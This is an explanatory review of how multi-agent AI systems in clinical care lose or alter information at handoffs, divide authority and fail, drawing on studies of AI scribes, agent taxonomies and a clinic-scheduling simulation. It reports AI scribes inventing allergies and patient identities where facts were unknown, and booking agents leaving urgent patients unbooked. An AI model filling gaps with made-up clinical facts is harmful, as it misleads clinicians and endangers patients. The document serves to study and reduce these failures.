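# Coordination errors between AI agents in clinical care and how they are detected

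## How AI agents share clinical work, and what counts as a coordination error

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over several steps, usually a large language model, which reads and generates text. The agent can also use tools, such as a search of the patient record or a dose calculator. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs affect one another's work. In a hospital, one agent might read the record, another interpret a scan, a third propose treatment and a fourth book the appointment.

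*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) points out that each agent in a multi-agent system typically sees only part of the situation and has to get the rest from the others. The patient's safety therefore depends on the information agents pass to each other as well as on how well each one works. A coordination error is a failure that comes from how agents exchange, divide or combine work, and not from one agent's mistake alone. Similar errors happen between clinicians at shift changes and ward transfers, when a detail that one clinician knew never reaches the next.

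### Four ways of sharing the work

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before it. A radiology pipeline might start with an agent that describes what an image shows. A second agent turns the description into a report, and a third checks the report before a radiologist signs it. This is the most common design in research. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a count in which 45% of clinical multi-agent studies used it.

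A panel gives the same case to several agents and combines their views in a final step. The human equivalent is the multidisciplinary team meeting, where surgeons, oncologists and radiologists decide a cancer patient's treatment together. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) proposes a panel of agents for that meeting. Some panels combine views by counting votes. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested a panel in which a moderator agent kept only the conclusions that at least two of three specialist agents had reached independently. Other panels hold a debate, in which the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

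An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects their results. About 36% of the studies in the same count used one. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* describes one for primary care, where family doctors must identify the few headaches caused by another disease. The system splits the search for warning signs among specialist agents. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* proposes a system that would run a genomic agent and a lifestyle-risk agent in parallel and pass both outputs to a third agent, which would write the explanation, while clinicians would still make the decisions.

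Nobody designs the fourth arrangement. A hospital buys a note-writing tool from one company, a remote-monitoring service from another and an automated triage line from a third, and all three act on the same patient record. If the note-writing tool lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last month, the triage line may act on that entry. In *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an editorial on nurse staffing, Park and Newbold (2026) observe that AI reaches wards through purchasing, one contract at a time, and seldom as a decision about nursing.

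Ordinary hospital practice is closest to this last arrangement, although most of the products involved are not yet full agents. According to Park and Newbold, most clinical AI in use is narrow, supervised and confined to particular workflows. It either runs a fixed procedure or makes recommendations and leaves the action to a person. They cite the American Hospital Association's annual survey, in which the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. These figures measure how many hospitals have such tools, not how often one tool's output feeds another.

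The evidence for the three designed arrangements comes mainly from tests on examination questions, written case descriptions and archived notes. The headache system, for example, was tested on clinical vignettes, which are short invented or edited cases.

### Why developers divide the work

Developers say they use more than one agent because a specialist agent can have its own tools and reference material, and a reviewing agent can catch another's mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that single-agent radiology models produced hallucinations (statements with no basis in the evidence) in 8–15% of outputs, and that cross-checking between agents, combined with document retrieval, brought the rate close to zero. Those experiments used synthetic or curated test sets, so the rate in a working department is unknown.

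*Agentic systems in computational pathology* sets a stricter standard, under which dividing the work is most defensible when the evidence comes from sources too different for one validated model, when each step depends on the result of the last, and when a human can inspect the evidence behind the output. The same review cites a benchmark of generalist clinical agents in which accuracy rose by a statistically non-significant 0.5–8.9%, while the agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Spieser and colleagues put the increase in token use from multi-agent systems at 15 to 50 times, and *ConfAgents* (2025) reports that a multi-agent consultation on medical examination questions can take nearly 50 times as long as a single answer, often for a marginal gain.

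Against that background, a study from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, which appeared in *npj Health Systems* in March 2026, stands out because it found the opposite on cost. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, asked what happens when many unrelated requests arrive at once. They used three kinds of task:

- finding the right abstract among 234,650 records of cancer research
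- pulling a specified field out of a hospital discharge note
- solving a medication-dose calculation.

In one condition, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker agent, which had one tool and saw only that task. Batches held 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks. The researchers ran ten batches of each size through four language models in both conditions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

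| | Single agent, 5 tasks | Single agent, 80 tasks | Orchestrator, 5 tasks | Orchestrator, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four models | 73.1% | 16.6% | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Tokens, GPT-4.1-mini | 25,000 | 3.9 million | 3,700 | 60,000 |
| Hours to finish, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.9 | 100.5 | 2.7 | 36.6 |

The study's 65-fold saving in computing refers to tokens used by one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, at the heaviest load. The saving probably arises because the single agent reprocessed a growing conversation at each of hundreds of turns, while each worker read a short prompt once or twice. At five tasks, however, the orchestrated design took about three times as long as the single agent. Panels, by contrast, use more computing because several agents read the same case and then read each other's output.

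The gain is real, but it came only from splitting the batch, since the workers never conferred. Klang and colleagues did not test the obvious cheaper alternative of giving one agent the same tasks one at a time, nor did they test clinical judgement. Two of the models often failed to return any usable output on large batches, which makes the comparison of cost and time less reliable. Even the better design got about a third of its answers wrong at 80 tasks, and some of those tasks were dose calculations. In its announcement, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, the Mount Sinai health system says the next step is trials in clinical settings with real-time patient data.

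### Whether voting explains the gain

Several agents that confer may outperform one simply because they produce more answers, whether or not they discuss them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by comparing debate with a vote that picked the most common first answer from five agents, without discussion. The comparison covered two, three and five rounds of debate on seven general benchmarks. With Llama 3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62%, the best form of debate 70% and the vote 72%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72%, 74% and 77%.

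In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself. Suppose all five agents give weight 3 to the right drug and weight 2 to a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 3/5. Each agent sees five answers, of which three are right on average. Its weights become 6 and 4 on average, so its expected probability of being right is still 3/5. In general, if *p*ₜ is an agent's belief in the correct answer after round *t*, the expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁ is *p*ₜ, which makes the sequence of beliefs a martingale. Debate therefore changes beliefs without improving them on average. A majority vote amplifies a small advantage. If five independent answers are each right with probability 3/5,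 the majority is right about 68% of the time.

It is less clear how far this applies to medicine. For Qwen, the vote's whole lead over the best debate comes from arithmetic problems. On the benchmark's professional medicine questions, every form of debate (80.5–81.6%) slightly beat the vote (79.4%) with Qwen, but the vote (82.0%) beat every form of debate with Llama. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites, alongside the theory, a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can improve on the first vote under other assumptions. A medical system in *MMedAgent-RL* (2025), in which a triage agent routes image questions to specialists, reportedly beat voting baselines by 18%, but its developers had also trained it for the task, so the gain can't be attributed to collaboration alone.

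In the clinical experiment by Jang and colleagues, multi-agent designs scored higher than a single model in 23 of 36 comparisons. The researchers also checked the written reasoning, which a clinician may act on, for false or unsupported claims. The rate of such claims changed clearly in only 12 comparisons, falling in four and rising in eight. The experiment did not include a simple vote for comparison.

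The objection that a vote might do as well as discussion applies to panels, where every agent answers the same question from the same evidence. It is mostly irrelevant to a pipeline or a set of separately bought products, because those agents do different jobs and have nothing to vote on. If a vote would have done as well in a panel, the discussion adds expense and lets errors spread from one agent to another.

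### A test for coordination errors

A useful test for whether a failure in a multi-agent system is a coordination error is whether it would disappear if the exchange between the agents were sound and the quality of each agent's work stayed the same. An exchange is sound when information that one agent has and another needs arrives complete and unaltered, and when somebody compares decisions that affect each other before anyone carries them out. A failure that would remain despite a sound exchange belongs to an individual agent.

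If an imaging agent misses a small bleed on a head scan and reports the scan as normal, the treatment agent plans care based on that report and the summary agent repeats it to the ward. This is the imaging agent's mistake rather than a coordination error, because the agents would have passed on the same wrong reading even if they had communicated perfectly. Agreement among the three agents adds no evidence that the scan is normal, since only the imaging agent saw it.

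Suppose a patient has a severe penicillin allergy. The record agent finds the allergy but leaves it out of its summary, and the treatment agent prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin that suits the infection described. If the summary had included the allergy, the same treatment agent would have chosen another drug. Because a sound exchange would have prevented the failure, this is a coordination error, specifically a handoff error. A handoff is the transfer of information or responsibility from one agent to another, or from an agent to a clinician.

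In the third case, neither agent makes a mistake on its own. One starts a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat while another orders ibuprofen for joint pain. Each order is reasonable given the information that agent has about the patient, but together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. Both agents would pass if the hospital tested them separately. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw on safety engineering for the general point that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed.

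### Where the test gives no clear answer

Small changes to these cases make the answer much less certain. Suppose that three agents on a panel all received the head scan, and two of them saw the bleed but dropped it after reading the first agent's confident report. A sound exchange would have preserved their findings, so the failure is now a coordination error, specifically false agreement, which is agreement not based on independent checks of the evidence. Now suppose that the other two agents could have opened the scan but never did. Whether a sound exchange includes a second look depends on what the designers asked of those agents. If the designers never decided, the test cannot settle the case.

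The allergy case has a similar weakness. If the record agent's only job is to write summaries, the omission is both poor work and poor exchange, so it makes no sense to repair one while holding the other fixed. The practical solution is to compare what the sender had with what the receiver needed. The omission counts as a coordination error if the record agent found the allergy but did not pass it on, and as the agent's own mistake if it never found the allergy. The difficulty is clearest with orchestrators, because all they do is divide and combine work. It seems sensible to count an orchestrator's bad assignment as a coordination error, even though a single agent made it.

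Many failures also have more than one cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies errors in failed debates, and it can assign several errors to one debate and different labels to the same behaviour. For example, a drift away from the right answer can count as a failure of group decision in one debate and a failure to preserve a correction in another. The test can show that coordination contributed to a failure, but identifying a single cause is harder.

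### MAST, the general taxonomy of failures

The most widely cited attempt to classify such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, based on traces, which are time-ordered records of each agent's inputs, messages and actions. Six human experts contributed to the analysis, which covered seven software frameworks for multi-agent systems and more than 200 tasks. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the data instead of choosing them in advance. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the finished task.

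A language model then applied the categories to a larger set of 1,642 traces. Its labels agreed with human annotators' labels at a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures in the latest revision. The more commonly cited figure, 37%, comes from an earlier version. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives it as 36.94%, from a little over 200 traces, and Park and Newbold apply the older percentage to the newer set of more than 1,600. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checking agents' outputs at each handoff, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they differ between revisions.

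Neither percentage measures coordination errors as the test defines them. The 32% includes 13.2 points for cases in which an agent's action does not match its own stated reasoning, which looks like one agent's fault. Without those cases, the share falls to about 19%. The 32% also leaves out some coordination errors, because MAST places the loss of conversation history under system design, and some of those losses would pass the test as failures of exchange.

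The larger difficulty for hospitals is that the traces came mostly from programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks, with no patient record and no clinician waiting for a handoff. A program that does not run is usually noticed quickly, but a missing allergy may go unnoticed until the patient reacts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also notes that the systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that several MAST modes make no sense when each agent keeps its own private context. Products that a hospital has bought from different companies are much closer to that second situation. MAST therefore gives hospitals a vocabulary but no estimate of how often their own systems will fail. Researchers have begun to build clinical lists, such as the ten failure modes of MedAgentAudit, the audit of six medical frameworks in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals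 risks of false consensus* (2025).

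## Handoff errors: information lost or altered between agents

Suppose an old clinic letter records that a patient developed a rash while taking penicillin as a child, and that nobody established whether the drug caused it. The fact that matters for later treatment, "penicillin allergy, reaction uncertain", must pass intact through two handoffs in a three-agent pipeline. A record agent finds the letter and summarizes it, a treatment agent reads the summary and chooses an antibiotic, and an ordering agent turns the choice into a prescription.

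If the summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, the treatment agent may choose amoxicillin. If the record agent attaches the allergy to the wrong patient, the allergic patient's record lacks the warning and the other patient's record contains a false one. An agent can also change the drug's name, for example by replacing "penicillin" with "penicillamine", a drug for Wilson's disease. A treatment agent that reads "penicillamine allergy" may see no reason to avoid amoxicillin.

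The summary may also keep the allergy but omit the doubt about it. The treatment agent will then avoid a whole family of antibiotics, perhaps in favour of a less suitable one, and nobody will think to test whether the allergy is real, so the mistake is less safe than it looks. It is also hard to spot, because "penicillin allergy" reads as well as the longer version. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn more generally that fluent output can convey unjustified certainty.

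Commercial products already make versions of all four mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three AI scribes, which are programs that draft a clinical note from a conversation. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) contained at least one error that survived this check. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists. In one consultation, the note recorded a prescription but no allergy status, although the patient had answered the allergy question. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. One note halved a paracetamol dose, and another described a 32-year-old woman when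 the patient had given his name as John Smith.

A scribe's note is a handoff from an agent to the clinician who signs it, so these results don't measure handoffs between agents. The scribes also had no patient record to consult. The error rate depends heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of the suspected errors, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The study is therefore better evidence that such errors occur in commercial products than of how often they occur.

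### Four types of handoff error

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted handoff errors into four types while developing AgentAsk, a program that asks questions about messages between agents. Their annotators examined every message in 824 logs of multi-agent runs and agreed closely on the labels (kappa = 0.84).

| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of errors | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
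| Data gap | The message omits something the receiver needs | 29.1% | The summary leaves out the allergy |
| Referential drift | Sender and receiver use the same words for different things | 27.3% | "The scan" means Monday's CT to one agent and Thursday's MRI to another |
| Signal corruption | The message carries a wrong fact, unit or structure | 36.8% | 50 micrograms of a thyroid drug becomes 50 milligrams |
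| Capability gap | The task reaches an agent without the skill for it | 6.8% | A booking agent has to judge whether the allergy rules out a related antibiotic |

The clinical examples are illustrations, because the logs come from mathematics, programming and general knowledge tasks. The figure of 824 is the number of logs, not errors. The shares show how the errors divide among the types, not how likely a handoff is to fail. They also vary with the task. In the later experiments with AgentAsk, data gaps were the most common type at 36.8%, and signal corruption fell to 30.9%.

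Lost uncertainty has no category of its own. An annotator could call it a data gap, because a qualifier is missing, or signal corruption, because the remaining statement is wrong. A hospital that adopted these categories would probably want to count lost uncertainty separately.

Signal corruption also includes mistakes that a perfect handoff would not prevent. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculates Tuesday's reading as a quarter of the whole book, so it tells the next agent that 50 pages are left instead of 60. Under the test for coordination errors, this is the agent's own mistake. Signal corruption, the largest of the four categories, therefore mixes handoff errors with individual errors that were passed on in a handoff.

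### Asking a question before the message goes on

AgentAsk tries to stop both kinds of error before the next agent acts on them. A separate small language model, with about four billion parameters, reads each message together with the original task, the identities of the sender and receiver, and their recent exchange. This model, rather than the receiving agent, then either lets the message through or writes one short question and chooses which agent should answer it. In the allergy case, it might ask the record agent whether anyone had confirmed the reaction to penicillin.

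The small model learned this in two stages. First it imitated a stronger model, which had gone through logged messages and marked whether each needed a question, of what type and for whom. Then it practised on live tasks and received a score for each decision:

- +1 for a question that made further questions at that handoff unnecessary
- −1 for a question that left another one necessary
- 0 for letting the message through.

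Agents lost points for asking repeated questions within a short period and earned points for a correct final answer to the whole task. The aim was to maximize the expected success rate within a fixed budget for extra computing and delay. In one framework, imitation alone raised average accuracy by less than half a point, while the full training, which included practice, raised it by 3.3 points.

Across four multi-agent frameworks and five benchmarks, AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. The 4.69 points reported in the paper's abstract come from a version that used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 to ask the questions. The abstract also reports added delay and cost below 10%. In the detailed results, cost rose by at most 9.7%, but the added delay reached 19% on one benchmark.

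Some of the gain may have little to do with handoffs. In the book problem, AgentAsk asked whether "one quarter" referred to the remainder after Monday, which nearly gives the correction. A second model had read the problem and found the mistake, and that check might have helped a single agent just as much.

The results by error type also need careful interpretation. AgentAsk needed only one question for 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted signals, compared with 58.3% of referential drift cases and 49.5% of capability gaps. However, a confident false answer can end the questioning just as a true one can. Benchmark problems also have definite answers, so they don't test whether an agent would admit that nobody knows, which is the honest reply about the childhood rash.

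### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff replaces free text with a schema, a fixed list of fields and rules for what each may contain. Software can then reject an incomplete message before the next agent acts on it. The table shows how the record agent might fill in a schema for the allergy. It also lists, beside each entry, an error that Fox and colleagues found in the scribes' notes and that the field is meant to prevent. The counts are of findings, and one error can produce several.

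| Required field | Entry | Matching error in the scribes' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identifier | Hospital number 4471902 | Invented name or sex (93 findings) |
| Finding | Rash while taking penicillin | A skin cream became an antihistamine tablet |
| Source | Clinic letter, 12 March 2009 | History from a remote consultation became a physical examination (42 findings) |
| Time | Childhood, exact date unknown | "Yesterday" and similar phrases became calendar dates (44 findings) |
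| Uncertainty | Suspected, never confirmed | An inaudible answer became a definite aspirin allergy |
| Pending tasks | Allergy test, not yet requested; family doctor responsible | Planned tests became completed ones (32 findings) |

A schema reliably catches a missing field, a date in the future, a dose without a unit or a hospital number with too few digits. It also catches a handoff that leaves out uncertainty, because the uncertainty field cannot be blank.

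A required field can lead a language model to invent an entry. In all the patient identity errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, the AI scribe filled a gap with a made-up detail instead of marking it as unknown. "Unknown" therefore has to be a valid entry in every field where it could be true, and the software should not treat it as a failure.

A schema cannot catch a false statement that is in the correct form. If the record agent writes "confirmed" where the letter supports only "suspected", the message passes every rule. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted 416 errors, one at a time, into correct runs of tasks in a simulated patient record and tested several ways of finding them. In 60 cases, Ghafouri replaced a clinical code with a different but valid one, so that the order was for the wrong test, drug or referral. A rule-based checker caught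 none of the 60, although it could consult the patient record and did far more than inspect the format. It also missed 70% of the cases in which Ghafouri changed the unit of a dose or measurement but kept the number.

The source field is the best protection against such errors, but only if somebody uses it. A second agent or a clinician can open the letter of 12 March 2009 and see the word "suspected". With free text, they might not know which of several hundred documents to open.

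Hospitals have long used structured handoffs between clinicians. One well-known format, I-PASS, covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared error rates at nine hospitals before and after junior doctors on children's wards began using it. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries from care by 30%. The programme also included training and observed practice, and the study had no concurrent comparison group, so the format alone may not explain the declines. In the synthesis step, the receiver repeats the main points back and asks questions. A schema has no equivalent step, so a system of agents would also need something like AgentAsk.

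### Silent errors of patient identity

A wrong patient identifier is a particularly dangerous well-formed false statement, because every later step can be correct and still harm someone. An agent that places the correct order in another patient's record can truthfully report that it placed the order. Ghafouri inserted 60 wrong identifiers by replacing the record number in a read or write request with that of another real patient. In half of these cases, the agent's final answer was the same as without the error.

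Anyone who sees only that report cannot notice the mistake. When the AI judges in the experiment saw only the final answer and it was unchanged, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. The rule-based checker, which verified the patient's identity at each action, caught all 60 wrong-patient errors.

This makes identity errors easier to prevent than most others, provided that software compares each request with the original task. Comparing it only with the previous agent's message isn't enough, because if the record agent passes on the wrong number, the treatment and ordering agents will both use it and all three messages will match.

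These errors were inserted deliberately, so they don't show how often agents confuse patients. Ghafouri also ran the checker on unmodified runs. It flagged nine of the 587 that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result, and none involved the wrong patient. This is mildly reassuring, but each run involved one agent working on one task. Agents that pass many patients' details to one another have more opportunities to mix up patients.

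### Whether long chains must be unreliable

If every handoff carries some risk, a longer pipeline should be less reliable. In *Beyond Single Systems*, a paper on AI in radiology, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculate that if five agents work in sequence and each is 95% accurate, the whole system is right in 0.95⁵ of cases, or about 77%. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that early errors in long-range planning compound over every later step.

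The multiplication is correct, but it depends on three assumptions that Salehi and colleagues do not state: the agents' errors are independent, no agent corrects an earlier error, and every error makes the result wrong.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others. Suppose each of five agents in a chain is right 99% of the time for nine patients in ten, and 59% of the time for the tenth. Each agent's average accuracy is still 95%, but the chain gets 0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.59⁵ of cases right, which is about 86%. If errors were independent, it would get 77% right. At 95% average accuracy, the share of cases without any error can range from 75%, if no two agents err on the same patient, to 95%, if all five err on the same patients. The 77% figure is therefore close to the worst possible result.

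*PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on doctors' tasks in patient records, describes a failed run that contained four kinds of error. The agent retrieved a diagnosis code for a patient with adrenal insufficiency but left it out of its output. It also confused the primary and secondary forms of the disease, named a referral without ordering it, and repeated the wrong classification in its documentation. The example involves a single agent and was chosen to illustrate failure, so it cannot show how often such errors occur together.

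If later agents correct half of all errors, each step's effective accuracy rises to 97.5% and the chain's to 88%. But if the same checks also spoil 2% of correct results, the chain is right only 80% of the time, barely better than with no checks. Correction is most plausible when agents have overlapping evidence. In a lung cancer example from Salehi and colleagues, a CT agent marks three lymph nodes as suspicious and a PET agent finds little activity in one of them, so a later agent could notice the discrepancy.

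Not every error affects care. If only one error in five does, the chain produces a harmful result in about 5% of cases instead of 23%. In the scribes' notes, the reviewing models rated 71 of the 111 findings about allergies and medication as highly important, but only 2 of the 44 about invented dates.

All three corrections make long chains look better, but the calculation also assumes that handoffs between agents are perfect. Five agents in sequence have four handoffs. If each preserves the necessary information 98% of the time, the original 77% falls to 71%. A hospital would need to measure the accuracy of the whole pipeline, because it can't be worked out from the accuracy of the individual agents alone.

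### What happens when a misleading message arrives

Recovery is the premise researchers can test most directly, by giving an agent false information and seeing whether the final diagnosis changes. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, using simulated consultations based on 214 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A doctor agent spoke with a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. Another agent supplied test results, and all the agents ran on GPT-4.1.

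The doctor agent stated its best diagnosis after every turn, and the researchers measured how similar in meaning each diagnosis was to the previous one. They called a turn a "fault point" if the similarity was in the lowest tenth of all turns, meaning the diagnosis had just changed sharply. Many fault points came at turns two and three, and at turn eleven, when the specialist joined.

Just before the doctor agent's turn at a fault point, the system inserted a suggestion to consider a particular specialty and type of disease. An agent that knew the correct diagnosis wrote the suggestion, which was either right or wrong and came with or without reasons. The table gives the percentage of correct final diagnoses.

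| | No suggestion | Right | Right, with reasons | Wrong | Wrong, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 50 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 25 cases, during patient conversation | 60 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 25 cases, during specialist consultation | 60 | 60 | 52 | 40 | 48 |
| 25 cases, during both | 60 | 76 | 60 | 40 | 36 |

Wrong suggestions did little damage in the main comparison. The fall from 50% to 48% is a single case if the comparison used 50 cases, as a related experiment with the same baseline did. The other rows cover 25 cases with fault points in both conversations. In those cases, a wrong suggestion during the patient conversation reduced the number of correct diagnoses by seven. Recovery therefore seems to depend on the case, although the samples are so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

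The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 40% and losses of up to 6%, but these figures come from groups of cases with different baselines. The 40% gain appears to come from 21 hard cases, of which the system originally got 19% right. The 6% figure understates the harm, since the table shows a 28-point fall. The main comparisons also do not include the same suggestions at ordinary turns, so they cannot show that fault points are more vulnerable than other turns.

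Suggestions changed the agents' behaviour as well as their answers. The doctor agent ordered more tests and disagreed more often with the specialist after wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were correct, it tended to settle on a diagnosis earlier and sometimes did not consult the specialist.

Liu and colleagues assumed error-free communication between the agents, so their results do not show how often handoffs lose information. One of their transcripts suggests that an agent can recover from a false message if it still has the contrary evidence. The system suggested viral encephalitis for a patient with confusion, fever and stiffness. The doctor agent considered it, but pointed to the patient's rigidity, sweating and long-term use of haloperidol, an antipsychotic, and kept a dangerous reaction to that drug as a strong possibility. It could do this because those details were still in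 its own conversation. A treatment agent that receives only the words "penicillin allergy", without the source of the claim, has no such evidence.

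## Information and authority divided between agents

A multi-agent system can also fail even when every message arrives intact. Sometimes no agent has all the facts needed for a decision. In other cases, the agent that notices a problem has no authority to fix it, or two agents both have the authority and each leaves the job to the other.

Dennis Ashfold, an invented 77-year-old patient, takes warfarin, a blood thinner that clinics monitor with a blood test called the INR. At 8:00 he phones his clinic to move next week's test. At 9:16 his daughter phones about her own inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions that an emergency dentist has just put her father on metronidazole. That antibiotic can raise his INR sharply, and his chart has a standing instruction to test him on the day he starts any such medicine. He therefore needs an appointment today, but the agent handling his request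 hasn't been told about the metronidazole, and the other agent heard about it only in passing, on his daughter's call.

### A clinic with one agent per caller

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a morning at a fully booked outpatient clinic. To schedule an urgent patient in time, an agent has to give them a routine patient's slot, then rebook and notify the routine patient. A booking counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one.

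The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent, called the coordinator, handled every caller without delegating. In the second, a peer-to-peer team of 17 to 52 agents, each caller had a separate agent. These agents shared the calendar and patient notes and could message one another. In the third, a silent team, agents shared the same calendar and notes but could not exchange messages.

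The 24 scenarios covered 12 medical problems in two versions each. In the assembled version, the patient gives all the urgent facts in one call. In the scattered version, the facts arrive over two to five calls, as they do for Ashfold. The table gives the success rates for the coordinator and the peer-to-peer team.

| Model | Assembled, coordinator | Assembled, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
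|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

The team did worse than the coordinator in every comparison, but the reasons differed by model. Scattering the facts divides them between agents and also makes the urgency harder to recognize, because Ashfold's own call now sounds routine. Only the second problem affects a coordinator, which hears every call. With GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator lost 4 points when the facts were scattered and the team lost 36, so nearly all of the team's loss came from dividing the facts. With Sonnet 5, the coordinator lost 29 points and the team lost 40, which suggests that most of the difficulty was in connecting the facts, even when one agent had all of them.

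Opus 5 is the exception. Scattering the facts made almost no difference to it, yet its team was 12 points behind the coordinator even when the patient's own agent had every fact from the first call. One possible reason is that the coordinator controlled all the routine bookings that stood in the way, while in a team that control was split between agents, and cancelling another agent's booking took a second, confirming step. An office memo allowed every agent to take a routine slot on clinical grounds without asking, so the agents had the authority but may have been slower to use it. The experiment can't settle this, because moving from a coordinator to a team divides the information and the calendar at the same time.

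Messages between agents did not generally help. Silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. On the runs that both completed, Opus 5's silent team succeeded in 81.0% and its peer-to-peer team in 69.5%. Agents could already pass on facts through the shared notes, and sending a message ended an agent's turn, which may have delayed some bookings.

### What happened to patients who missed their deadline

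Paliskara and colleagues followed up the urgent patients whom the two Claude peer-to-peer teams failed to book in time. Each column covers 4,180 urgent patients, and the percentages are shares of those not booked in time.

| Outcome | Opus 5, assembled | Opus 5, scattered | Sonnet 5, assembled | Sonnet 5, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the deadline | 996 | 1,034 | 545 | 2,297 |
| Appointment on a later day | 75.1% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
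| Same day, wrong specialty | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.4% | 5.2% |
| Alternative to an appointment | 23.2% | 34.6% | 53.0% | 78.5% |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 7.4% | 16.3% | 2.4% |

Most of these patients got a later appointment or some alternative, which makes the failures easy to overlook. Opus 5's agents tended to book a later day instead of displacing a routine patient. Sonnet 5's agents usually offered an alternative, such as self-care advice, the emergency department or a place on the waiting list. The waiting list is the most troubling of these, because under the clinic's procedure nobody checks it. An agent can add a patient to the list and close the call, but no other agent then has the job of finding that patient a slot.

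Missing information explains only some of the failures. In the scattered scenarios, some agent had every urgent fact by the end of the morning for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's team missed and 47% of those whom Sonnet 5's team missed. This measure is loose, because the last fact may have arrived too late or reached an agent that wasn't dealing with the patient. A stricter measure counts only the cases where the agent that last acted for the patient had all the facts at that point. For Opus 5's team, this was true of 57% of missed patients and, the published totals imply, about 70% of those booked in time, so having all the facts made a fairly small difference. It made a much larger difference for Sonnet 5's team, where the figures were 38% and about 86%.

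The most effective remedy was a set of three instructions to every agent:

- don't substitute anything for a same-day visit unless a clinician has said the patient can wait
- act on what a caller says about another patient
- book the appointment before ending the call.

Success across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Under the second instruction, the agent that hears about the antibiotic is responsible for Ashfold and must open his chart and book the test itself. With Sonnet 5, replacing that instruction with one about searching the calendar less reduced success to 82.9%. With Opus 5, the choice of second instruction made little difference as long as the first was included.

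With the instructions, both teams scored higher than their coordinators, which had scored 84.3% and 74.2%. This doesn't show that a team is better, because the coordinators never received the instructions and might have improved too.

### Why a single agent had to be able to solve the tasks

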